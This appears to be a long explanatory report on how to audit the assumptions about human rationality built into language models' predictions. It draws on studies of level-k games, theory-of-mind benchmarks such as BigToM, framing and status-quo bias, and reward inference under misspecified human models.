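In the standard example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. Level-0 players don't think strategically, and if they pick at random they average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. Repeating this reasoning without end leads to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own number.

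People usually stop after one or two steps of reasoning. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) cites an experiment by Duffy and Nagel in which 73% of players reasoned at level 1 or 2 and less than 5% at level 3. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses 36.7 as the average human guess.

In a large group, dividing a player's guess by two-thirds gives the average that the player expects, but not how the player expects the guesses to be distributed. A player who guesses 22 might expect everyone to pick 33, or a third of the group to pick 0 and the rest to pick 50.

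The level of reasoning assigned to a guess also depends on the assumed starting point. In Teo's tests, the largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, guessed 44.44 at every sampling temperature. That equals 100 × 2/3 × 2/3, so the model seems to have started from the top of the range and taken two steps. If the count starts from 50 instead, the same guess falls short of level 1.

### Human and artificial opponents

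Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 language models play the two-thirds game. Each played 50 times against humans, 50 against "other AI models" and 50 against "AI models like you". Twenty-one of the models guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI.

A guess of 20 implies an expected human average of 30. If the true average is about 37, the best guess is 24, so these models assumed that people reason slightly more deeply than they do, but still far from perfectly. GPT-4o is one of these 21 models, yet it predicted near-perfect maximising in the gambles. Its assumption about human rationality therefore seems to depend on the task, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

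The other seven models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose median guess was 50 against every kind of opponent, and GPT-4.1 nano, whose median guess was always 0.

Kim interprets the results as self-awareness, with models ranking themselves above other AIs and other AIs above humans. The gap between humans and AIs is large, but all 21 models show it because the group includes only models that did. The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is much weaker. The words "like you" lowered guesses by only about one point on average, and the median did not move in 13 of the 21 models. A learned association between AI and calculation could produce both results without any self-awareness.

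The models' assumption about AIs was also roughly accurate. When told they faced other AIs, the 21 models guessed 5.4 on average, so the winning guess in a group like theirs would be about 3.6.

### Inferring the assumed opponent from a table of payoffs

In a normal-form game, two players choose at the same time, and a table gives their payoffs. An auditor can set these payoffs to test a particular assumption. Abels and colleagues credit Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Nash trap*, with using language models' choices in such games to recover what the models assume about their opponents' reasoning. An invented example shows how this inference works. The table gives the model's payoffs, and the opponent always earns 1 point more from Right than from Left.

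| Model's move | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8 | 0 |
| Bottom | 3 | 4 |

If the opponent plays Right with probability p, Top earns 8(1 − p) on average and Bottom earns 3 + p, so Bottom is better when p is above 56%. A level-1 player, who assumes the opponent picks at random, chooses Top. A level-2 player expects the opponent to play Right for the extra point, so it chooses Bottom. Under the Boltzmann rule, an opponent plays Right more than 56% of the time if their β is above 0.22. So if a model is trying to maximise its average payoff and reliably chooses Bottom, it assumes a β of at least 0.22.

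Noise in the model's own choices makes it harder to infer what the model expects of its opponent. A model that picks Bottom 73% of the time may have a β of 1 and give Right a two-thirds probability, or it may have a β of 0.25 and be certain of Right. Raising the payoff for Top and Left from 8 to 20 separates the two cases, because the first model would then pick Bottom only 5% of the time, while the second would still pick it 73% of the time.

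Researchers also have to decide how to model the assumption. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) fits seven rules of choice to 144 games. These include quantal response equilibrium, in which each player correctly anticipates the other's errors, and cognitive hierarchy, in which players believe they face a mixture of opponents who reason at lower levels. If researchers fit only one rule, the assumption they recover partly depends on which rule they chose.

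A model might also choose Bottom out of caution, since its payoff is never less than 3. The same study identifies 48 games in which the safest action and the one with the highest possible payoff have the same average payoff against a random opponent. Preferring the safe action in those games is better evidence of caution. Abels and colleagues describe a related confusion, in which cooperation that looks like concern for the other player can come from a wrong expectation of what that player will do.

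### Opponents whose level is stated

An auditor can recover a player's level only if each level plays differently, and in many games they don't. Suppose two players claim shares of a pool of items. A level-1 player claims whatever a level-0 player would leave. A level-2 player claims whatever the level-1 player would leave, which is the level-0 player's share, so levels 0 and 2 make the same claim.

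Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built four games in which players at different levels make different choices, up to level 9 or 10. In one, each player picks a whole number from 50 to 70 and earns that many points. A player also earns a bonus of 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent, or 8 for being exactly 1 below. A level-0 player picks 70, a level-1 player 68 and a level-2 player 66. Four language models played against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct replies ranged from level 1 to level 10.

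When the prompt stated the opponent's level of reasoning, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro gave exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time. Above level 4, it consistently played one level too low.

The prompt's wording changed at the same point. It described the four shallowest opponents' thinking in everyday language and gave the rest a label such as "Level 6". Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of depth. When told it faced a Level 6 opponent, Sonnet 4.6 may have played level 6 instead of moving one level above it. Its written reasoning fits this explanation, because each step was a correct best reply but the chain stopped too early. Using the same wording for every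 opponent would test this directly.

Zhang and Sarkar also compared the depth implied by a model's reasoning with the depth it acted on. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the reasoning and extracted the move the tested model expected from its opponent. The implied depth is one level above the depth of that move, and the depth acted on comes from the number the tested model submitted. The two matched closely at every level, so when a model replied at the wrong depth, it had usually also stated the wrong expectation.

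### Opponents whose level the model must infer

In the second condition, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves but got no description of the opponent. Zhang and Sarkar generated these moves with the Boltzmann rule, after rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the range of results across the four models at β = 10, the least noisy setting. The last column compares the move the study counts as correct against a level-1 opponent with the move that earns the most on average, which can be calculated from the payoffs and the noise formula.

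| Game | Correct, level stated | Correct, from past moves | Within one level, from past moves | Counted as correct / earns most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% | 81–91% | 66 / 66 |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% | 14 / 14 |
| Auction in which both players pay their bids | 54–93% | 10–18% | 78–90% | 2 / 3 |
| Each demands part of 20 points | 49–88% | 1–3% | 1–6% | 18 / 15 |

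Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply when a model has to infer its opponent's depth of reasoning from past play. However, accuracy was lowest in the two games where the reply that earns the most differs from the one they count as correct.

In the last game, players whose demands add up to 20 or less get what they asked for. Otherwise the smaller demand earns 80% of its value and the larger earns nothing. If the demands are equal, both earn nothing. A level-1 opponent's best demand is 19, but the added noise means it demands 19 only 41% of the time. The study's answer of 18 earns nothing against most of the other demands and averages 5.9 points, while 15 averages 10.5. In the auction, the bid that earns the most is one above the study's answer, which would explain why the models were so often off by exactly one level.

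A similar problem affects the deepest opponent in the first game. In 64 of 80 trials, the models picked 70 where Zhang and Sarkar expected 50, although the models had identified the opponent almost exactly in their reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 move. But because this opponent's choices are noisy, picking 50 earns about 68 points on average, whereas picking 70 earns 70.

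The scoring therefore penalises a model that allows for the opponent's mistakes. It can also make a player who allows for noise look like a deep reasoner, because 15 is the demand a level-5 player makes against an opponent who never errs. Comparing the model with an informed observer would be fairer, as it was for the simulated travellers.

### Opponents of a fixed type

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two types of opponent they faced in a repeated two-action game. They varied the number of reasoning steps needed to identify the opponent's type.

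- With one step, the prompt stated how often each type played A, and the model only had to match the history to the closer one.
- With two steps, each type had one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds.
- With three steps, the types differed in their payoffs, so the model had to work out the equilibrium strategy for each set of payoffs and compare both with the history.

The larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time with one step and less than 65% with two. With three steps, accuracy stayed flat or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. The correct answer in the three-step version also depends on the opponent playing the equilibrium. A model that expected a level-1 opponent could reason correctly from the payoffs and still name the wrong type, so this version tests what the model assumes about the opponent's rationality as well as its reasoning.

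Sobotka and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' internal activity to recover their beliefs about how often the opponent played each action. Playing the best reply to the recovered belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. In Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement over random play, while the model's own play achieved only 34%. Part of this gap came from a bias towards the letter that labelled one of the actions. An auditor who inferred this model's beliefs from its moves would have underestimated what it knew about the opponent.

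By contrast, Zhang and Sarkar found that voiced and acted depth matched closely. This is probably in part because they asked the models to reason step by step, while Sobotka and colleagues' main prompt allowed only a single letter as the answer. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models updated their beliefs by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. As in the earlier inverse queries, this would make a fitted β fall over the game.

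*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used opponents that follow well-known strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. One 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each opponent. The prompt never named the game and showed only the last ten rounds. The table gives the model's performance at the end of its reasoning.

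| Opponent | Rule | Opponent identified | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates every round | 88% | 83% |
| Always defect | Defects every round | 96% | 94% |
| Random | Cooperates half the time | 26% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the model defects once, then always defects | 21% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the model's last move | 51% | 35% |

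A good move against the random opponent can be poor evidence that the model's assumption about its opponent was correct. Defecting is best against any opponent that ignores the other player's moves, so the model could play well without knowing which opponent it faced.

Reasoning made the model's moves worse against only one of the five strategies, tit-for-tat, where it lowered the probability of the best move from 71% to 35%. After both players defect for several rounds, tit-for-tat looks the same as always defect, and the model increasingly confused the two. In 95% of the rounds where its final answer was wrong, the model had earlier named tit-for-tat and then changed its answer.

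Some of these misidentifications were reasonable, because the ten visible rounds could fit both opponents. The moves were harder to justify. The prompt gave each round a 70% chance of leading to another, so cooperating once would lose 1 point against an opponent that always defects and gain about 3.7 against tit-for-tat. Continuing to defect is therefore a mistake if the probability of tit-for-tat is above 21%, even if always defect is more likely.

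### Recall of famous games

Textbooks and research papers discuss the two-thirds game and the prisoner's dilemma at length, so a language model may repeat a solution it has read without working out what the opponent will do. Leaving out the game's name only partly prevents this, because the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are themselves a textbook example. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues that people depart from the rational solution because they have limited capacity to compute it, whereas language models retrieve it. On this view, models' departures should almost vanish in famous games and take a non-human form in new ones. The paper presents no new experiments.

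Kim's results don't quite fit a simple version of this view, because models that only repeated the textbook solution would have guessed 0 against humans too. But textbooks also report what people guess, so a median guess of 20 could come from remembering those experiments. The guess would then reflect a real assumption about people, but one that might not extend beyond this game.

Teo's experiments with Qwen 2.5 further support the objection. Across 360 combinations of model size and settings, the models played a ten-round public goods game in which each token contributed returned 0.4 to each of four players. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, but the models' average contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The largest instruction-tuned model gave more when the game had no fixed end, but at nearly every temperature it did not cut its contribution in an explicitly final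 round. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a contribution level for a type of game and keep to it throughout.

This evidence is weaker on depth of reasoning because a selfish player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Every level from 1 upwards should therefore contribute nothing, so contributions can't distinguish these levels. The models also all come from one older family and have at most 32 billion parameters, and Teo notes Affonso's (2026) finding that frontier models do defect in the last round.

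Studies that alter famous games offer a more direct test. Zhang and Sarkar cite two. Nie and colleagues (2026) found that models performed much worse when randomly generated payoffs replaced named games, and Georgousis and colleagues (2026) found that models kept playing the familiar strategy after the payoffs changed and made it wrong.

Zhang and Sarkar's own ring game provides contrary evidence. Five players sit in a circle, and each earns a bonus for picking a number exactly 3 below the left neighbour's or exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. The correct moves for levels 0 to 6 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and 12, so a model that kept subtracting 3 would go wrong at level 4. The game was also new, so the answers were unlikely to be in the training text. Three of the four models still gave the exact move in 71% to 87% of trials when the prompt stated the opponent's level. These models can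 therefore work out a reply to an opponent whose level they are told. The result doesn't show what depth they would assume in people playing an unfamiliar game, because the prompt stated it.

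## Changing one fact at a time: counterfactual queries

When Zhang and Sarkar told a language model that its opponent reasoned at level 4 instead of level 3, they changed one fact about the opponent and kept the game the same. An auditor can do the same with any fact about a person or a situation, and the evidence from such a counterfactual query is how much the model's answer changes. If the model has a stable assumption about how people choose, then a single noise level, horizon and set of biases should predict its answers to every version of the question, including versions the auditor left out of the fit. If each version needs different values, the fitted values don't help predict the answer to a new one.

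### What each assumption predicts

Suppose a person can take 6 points now or wait four steps for 10, and a language model gives an 88% probability that they wait. At least three different people would produce that figure:

- a noisy person, with a β of 0.5 and no discounting
- an impatient person, with a β of 1 and a discount factor of 0.946, who values the 10 points at 8
- a careless person, who picks at random 24% of the time and otherwise always takes the better option

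The table gives the probability of waiting for each of them after a single change to the question.

| Change | Noisy | Impatient | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Both rewards double | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| The wait grows from 4 steps to 8 | 88% | 60% | 88% |
| A third option offers 1 point now | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| The person thinks there is only an even chance that the 10 points are there | 38% | 12% | 12% |
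| The person is tired | 73% | 73% | 76% |
| The person is an expert | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Waiting is the only option | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Higher stakes expose the careless person and a longer delay exposes the impatient one, but neither change would separate all three by itself.

The third option is irrelevant in the sense that almost nobody would take it. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of waiting rather than taking the 6 points stay at 7.4 to 1 whatever other options are available, so a large change in these odds suggests a bias. People often find an option more attractive when a clearly worse version of it appears beside it. If the language model predicts this effect, and the effect adds 2 points to the value of the 6-point option, the predicted probability that the noisy person waits falls to 73%.

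In the original question, the person knows that the 10 points are there. If they instead think there is only a 50% chance of that, all three people should lean towards the 6 points. If the language model's answer stays near 88%, the model assumes the person knows facts that only the reader of the question knows. Noise alone can't produce that answer at any value of β.

To test tiredness or expertise, the auditor must also assume how each affects a person. The table assumes that tiredness halves β or doubles the share of random picks, and that expertise does the reverse. But tiredness might shorten the horizon instead. A noisy person who looks only three steps ahead waits about 5% of the time, so an answer far below 50% would suggest a shorter horizon. The auditor can also make the person an expert on something irrelevant, such as chess, to check whether the word "expert" alone changes the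 answer. Replacing the person with a monkey, as Liu and colleagues did, or a human opponent with an AI, as Kim did, changes so much at once that the auditor can't tell which parameter changed.

### Changing what a person has seen

For beliefs, the template is BigToM, which Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). It is a set of short stories in which the researchers could change one fact at a time. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. GPT-4 wrote the sentences for 200 such stories, and the researchers combined them into 25 conditions each, for a total of 5,000 questions. Some ask what a character believes, some ask what the character will do, and the hardest show what the character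 does and ask what the character believes.

Gandhi and colleagues gave a model credit for the version in which Noor misses the swap only if it also answered correctly when she sees the swap. A model that overlooked the swap altogether would answer "oat milk" both times, so scoring only the first version would make it appear to understand false beliefs. A further control replaces the swap with an event that changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play.

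This scoring can show that an apparent improvement is only a shift towards one answer. Some variants of the stories state what the person believed at the start. On the hardest questions, adding that sentence raised GPT-4's accuracy from 53% to 77% when the person missed the event, but lowered it from 86% to 62% when they saw it. The share of stories with both versions right stayed at 40%. The sentence had pulled answers towards the old belief whether or not the person still held it, so a test with only false beliefs would have recorded a gain of 24 points. On the easier questions, GPT-4 got both versions right for 97% of the stories about beliefs and 79% of those about actions.

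People scored 82% and 72% on the two versions of the hardest questions. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about whether the person had noticed the event. The answer also depends on an assumption about rationality. If a diver goes down to collect an oyster that an octopus has already emptied, she probably thinks the pearl is still there. But an observer who expects people to act against their own beliefs fairly often should be less sure of that. BigToM doesn't measure this difference in confidence because it offers two answers and scores accuracy.

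Later models have improved unevenly. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) reports that five open-weight models answering directly got 81% to 95% of BigToM's belief questions right and 68% to 89% of its action questions. These are plain accuracies, so they aren't comparable with the stricter GPT-4 scores. In *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), three small models scored almost perfectly when they reasoned from what a person saw. When they inferred beliefs from actions, they scored 57.5% to 86% on true beliefs and 40% to 46.5% on false ones. Training can raise the scores quickly. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model went from 28.3% to 89.8%. Such a large gain in such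 a small model may reflect practice with this type of puzzle more than a general grasp of other minds.

A related study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied what GPT-5 and GPT-4o knew about an object's location, and asked them for the probability of each location from the point of view of someone with a false belief. GPT-5 gave close to 100% to the location that matched the false belief in every condition, while GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. The study counts GPT-5's answers as near-perfect. But as predictions of behaviour, they describe a person who almost never looks anywhere except where they believe the object is, which implies an extremely high β. A test of belief tracking can therefore give high scores to overconfident predictions that an audit of the noise level should catch.

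### Choices that carry no information

A forced choice is useless as a forward query, because everyone takes the only option, but it is the cleanest test as an inverse query. If the person could only wait, waiting has probability 1 under every goal, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between goals unchanged. This holds for any noise level, horizon or bias, so an observer who updates has made an inference error that no assumption about human rationality can explain.

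The forced-choice test can also correct other estimates. Suppose a language model starts at even odds between two goals, whose options differ by 2 points. After a free choice, it gives the matching goal a probability of 88%, which implies a β of 1. After a forced choice, it gives the same goal 70%, when it should have stayed at 50%. If the model favours the goal that matches the outcome by the same amount in both answers, subtracting that bias in log-odds lowers the implied β to about 0.6. The question has to make clear that someone else set the options, since a person who walks into a shop that sells only one thing has already made a choice by going there.

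Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, ran a closely related test on GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B. Their prompt introduced two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one although people "tend to treat them differently". In one condition, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 over 26, 111 over 109 and 413 over 407, as anyone who wants more money would. The models then had to state their own preference between a fixed sum in one currency and a coin flip that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Both models took the fixed sum more often when it was in the currency people had chosen. In every session, GPT-4o's written answer described people's choices as a preference for that currency.

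The choices are slightly more informative than the study supposes. Taking 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas shows that people don't value a Tana at more than about 1.5% above a Tenit. The prompt also said that people treat the two differently, so a careful reader could conclude that Tenits were probably the favourite. The size of the shift is harder to defend. In another condition, people gave up money for their currency by taking 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, which shows that they value a Tenit at least 9% more than a Tana. The models should have moved much further on that evidence, but the two effects were about equal. Yechiam and Tarabeih report an effect of 0.72 standard deviations for the weak evidence. For the strong evidence, they give 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another.

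The pull of people's taste was also weaker when following it reduced the expected winnings. When the evidence was strong and following people's taste did not reduce the expected winnings, 37.5% of sessions followed it. When following it halved the expected winnings, 17% did. These figures concern the models' own choices, so only GPT-4o's written remarks are direct evidence of what it infers about people.

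### Asking for a more human answer

An auditor can also leave the scenario alone and change the instruction about how human to be. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, did this with six classic choice problems. A total of 1,648 people chatted with a bot and then faced one problem each. Three problems tested framing, which is the effect of describing the same options differently, for example giving the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes. The other three tested status-quo bias, the pull of whatever a person already has. Several language models then received each participant's demographic details and conversation, and predicted the choice. The instruction came at three levels:

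- at level 1, the model was a participant in a research study
- at level 2, it was a human participant who should answer as naturally as in everyday life
- at level 3, it was a human who should "be highly susceptible to cognitive biases"

The table shows how strongly the framing affected the choices of people and GPT-4.1. It uses Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions and ranges from 0 (no difference) to 3.14 (a switch from nobody to everybody). In the demanding chat, people had to do sums and remember details before they chose.

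| Framing problem | People | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice, easy chat | 0.21 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| Risky choice, demanding chat | 0.73 | 2.45 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| Miles or minutes, easy chat | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Miles or minutes, demanding chat | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Car or public transport, easy chat | 0.23 | 2.22 | 2.09 | 0.35 |
| Car or public transport, demanding chat | 0.57 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 0.74 |

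GPT-4.1 exaggerated most of the framing effects even without any mention of bias. Explicitly asking for bias brought it closer to people on risky choices and transport, but made its effects too large on miles and minutes. The demanding chat is a version of the "tired" row in the earlier table. It strengthened two framing effects in people, which lowering β would not do, and GPT-4.1's effects on the same two problems also grew at level 3.

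Pilli and Nallur report a much larger overshoot for the status-quo problems. After the easy chat, the effects in people were 0.78 for a budget decision, 0.08 for an investment and 0.46 for a job offer. GPT-4.1 at level 3 scored 2.78, 2.77 and 2.19, which they interpret as strong bias even where people had none. A separate paper, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), describes the status-quo half of the experiment with the same participants and GPT-4.1 results, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

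The counts of people's choices in that paper don't support the comparison. In the investment problem, 74% of people chose the moderate-risk portfolio when they already held it, and 22% did when they held the high-risk one, which is a large status-quo effect of about 1.1. The reported 0.08 comes from comparing the share who kept the moderate portfolio, 74%, with the share who kept the risky one, 78%. The figures for the other two problems come from the same comparison. On this measure, a bias equally strong in both directions scores zero, and a person who always chooses the same option, whatever they hold, gets the highest score.

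If Pilli and Nallur computed GPT-4.1's figures in the same way, its 2.77 at level 3 means that it ignored the status quo, and its near-zero scores at levels 1 and 2 may mean that it expected everyone to keep what they had. Its accuracy on the investment problem fits that second reading. Always predicting "keep", or the moderate portfolio when there was nothing to keep, would be right for 76% of the 327 participants, which is also GPT-4.1's best reported accuracy on that problem. The overshoot on status-quo problems should therefore be recomputed from the model's own choices. So should part of the finding that GPT-4.1 matched people better than GPT-5 did, because half of the comparisons behind that finding use these figures.

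### What else can move an answer

A counterfactual query is informative only if the changed fact, and not a change in wording, moved the answer. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 243 versions of a story in which a character takes fruit from a nearby box or a distant basket. They then retold each version as a choice between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The character's beliefs and tastes were the same in each pair, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, and its inferences about what the character liked correlated at 0.18. Part of the mismatch could be reasonable, since people may mind an 85-minute wait more than a walk across a room. Stating the same penalty in points in both stories would rule out this explanation.

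Newer models may be steadier. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that current models cope with altered stories better than GPT-3 did, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes success on such tests as brittle under small changes of format. Either way, the auditor writes the original question in ten or so wordings and treats the spread of the answers as the margin of error. If the wordings give between 80% and 93%, a fall to 60% after a longer delay is a real change, but a fall from 88% to 84% after a third option appears is within the margin of error.

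The order of the options is easier to control for. In Pilli and Nallur's job problem, the option to stay came first in both status-quo versions, so a model that favoured the first option would have appeared to have a status-quo bias. The auditor should ask every question in both orders and average the log-odds. If the model gives waiting a probability of 88% when it comes first and 73% when it comes second, the log-odds are about 2 and 1. Their average is 1.5, or 82%, and position shifts the log-odds by 0.5 in either direction.

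Reasoning before answering can change the assumption that the auditor recovers, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo's predictions about gambles. In BigToM, asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its score on false-belief questions about actions from 81% to 88% but did not improve its strict score on the hardest questions. Adding one solved false-belief example to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on the hardest false-belief questions from 53% to 85%, but lowered it on the matching true-belief questions from 86% to 68%. The example seems to have pushed answers towards the kind of case it showed. The auditor should therefore fit each setting separately and rely on the fit that matches the intended use. For example, a planner that directly uses the model's next-word probabilities needs an audit without reasoning or examples.

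Recall is a more serious threat here than in the games, because psychology textbooks are full of framing and status-quo problems. Pilli and Nallur acknowledge that the models may be matching patterns from their training data. Written accounts of a bias can shift a model's behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed GPT-4o the abstract of one of three reviews of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. After a review that estimated the weight on losses at 1.96, GPT-4o's choices implied a weight of 1.79. After one that estimated it at 1.07, they implied 1.04, and with no review they implied 1.09. The prompt told GPT-4o to use only the information provided, so some of this effect comes from following that instruction. But in a separate test without the instruction, reports about 43 people and about 10,583 people had nearly the same influence, although the smaller sample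 deserves less trust.

To control for recall, the auditor should pair each famous problem with a disguised one that has the same structure but new numbers and a new setting. It helps to choose numbers for which the textbook answer differs from the one the fitted parameters predict. If the parameters predict the model's answer to the disguised problem but not to the famous one, the famous answer probably came from recall.

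The last threat is that a model may explain its answer with an assumption it didn't use. Muchovej and colleagues found that the mental states GPT-4o inferred from an action were often inconsistent with its own predictions of how people act. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions that would give other agents particular beliefs. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, a higher share than the human participants did, and its failures on written questions about beliefs did not predict which tasks it failed. Asking GPT-5 what people believe would therefore have been a poor way to predict how it acted on those beliefs.

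The auditor can test an explanation by changing the fact it cites. If a language model attributes its answer of 73% to the person being tired, the auditor deletes the tiredness and asks again. If the answer stays at 73%, the explanation was wrong, even if the answer is right. Pilli and Nallur ran a similar test on a larger scale, replacing each participant's side of the conversation with random text. GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed, so it had not been using what participants said to predict their choices.

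## What a wrong assumption costs, and how it can be corrected

An audit might find that a language model assumes a β of 1 where people's choices imply 0.25, or that people plan further ahead than they do. These errors cause harm when someone uses the model's probabilities to infer what people want, because a wrong assumption about how people choose leads to wrong conclusions about their preferences.

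### Errors of size and errors of direction

In the choice between options worth 10 and 8, the wrong β made the observer too confident after three picks. Over a long record of choices, it instead makes the observer underestimate how much the options differ. If people take the better option 62% of the time, an observer that assumes a β of 1 concludes that the options differ by 0.5 points, when they really differ by 2. Its estimates of all other differences shrink by the same factor, so the order and the proportions are still right. The mistake matters when the observer compares the estimate with something it learned another way. For example, if the better restaurant requires a longer walk that takes 1 point off its value to the person, an assistant that puts the difference at 0.5 will recommend the worse restaurant.

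Assuming the wrong planning horizon can make an observer infer the reverse of an agent's preference. The simulated agent that looked four steps ahead picked berries because the orchard was six steps away, but an observer that assumed full planning concluded that it cared little for apples. Watching the agent pick berries for another week would only make the observer more certain of this mistake.

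Skalse and Abate (2022) generalise this distinction in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward from behaviour. They call an assumed model of behaviour robust to a particular error if an observer using it with unlimited data would still arrive at a reward equivalent to the true one. Their strict standard of equivalence requires both rewards to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, while their looser one only requires them to agree on the best.

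Their central lemma gives a simple test for this. The assumed model tolerates a kind of person exactly when that person behaves as the model would predict for someone with an equivalent reward. If the model assumes a β of 1, a person with a β of 0.25 passes, because they choose as someone with a β of 1 would if every reward were a quarter of the size, and dividing all rewards by four doesn't change any ranking. The Boltzmann rule therefore tolerates any wrong β, as long as the assumed and true values are both above zero.

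The looser standard allows more departures from the Boltzmann rule. As Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Supervised Reward Inference*, an observer who assumes the rule will identify the best behaviour if the person takes the best action more often than any other. The careless person who picks at random 24% of the time also meets this condition. The berry-picker does not, because its usual choice is not the best one.

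### How quickly the error grows

A person can fail Skalse and Abate's test by a little or by a lot. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the assumed model is slightly wrong. They measure the model's error by its divergence from the person's true probabilities, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

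Their first theorem, which is discouraging, applies when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose action probabilities differ from the model's by as little as one likes, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person has a sharp extra liking for exactly the actions that the observer saw. Suppose that drivers with one particular goal are a thousand times more likely to press the pedal at points within a sliver a millionth of its range wide. Only about one of their presses in a thousand lands there, so their overall behaviour hardly changes. But a press that does land there is thousand-to-one evidence for that goal, which an observer who doesn't know about the sliver misses.

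Hong and colleagues consider this construction too contrived to worry about in practice. In the pedal example, the observer goes badly wrong only if the recorded presses happen to be ones the driver rarely makes.

The second theorem gives a condition that rules out such cases. The logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the reward changes, by at least some amount c. This means that if increasing a reward makes an action less likely, increasing it further never makes that action more likely again. Under this condition, the average squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the divergence. In the running example, the divergence between 62% and 88% is 0.22. For differences of up to 2 points, an assumed β of 1 gives a c of about 0.1, so the inferred difference can be wrong by at most about 2 points, and the actual error is 1.5.

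The condition doesn't always hold. In one of the paper's examples, moving up is the best first step if a prize is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up might value the prize at 2 or at 8, and a small error in the model could switch the observer's estimate from one to the other. The bound also becomes useless when the assumed model predicts people's actions with near certainty, because c is then close to zero.

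For specific biases, the divergence grows at most in proportion to the bias, but this bound is very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the true one is 0.9, it only guarantees that the divergence is below 1,200.

Their experiments are more informative about typical errors. In three small grid worlds, simulated agents could stop at a nearby point worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3. Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, and others discounted the future too heavily. In both cases the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

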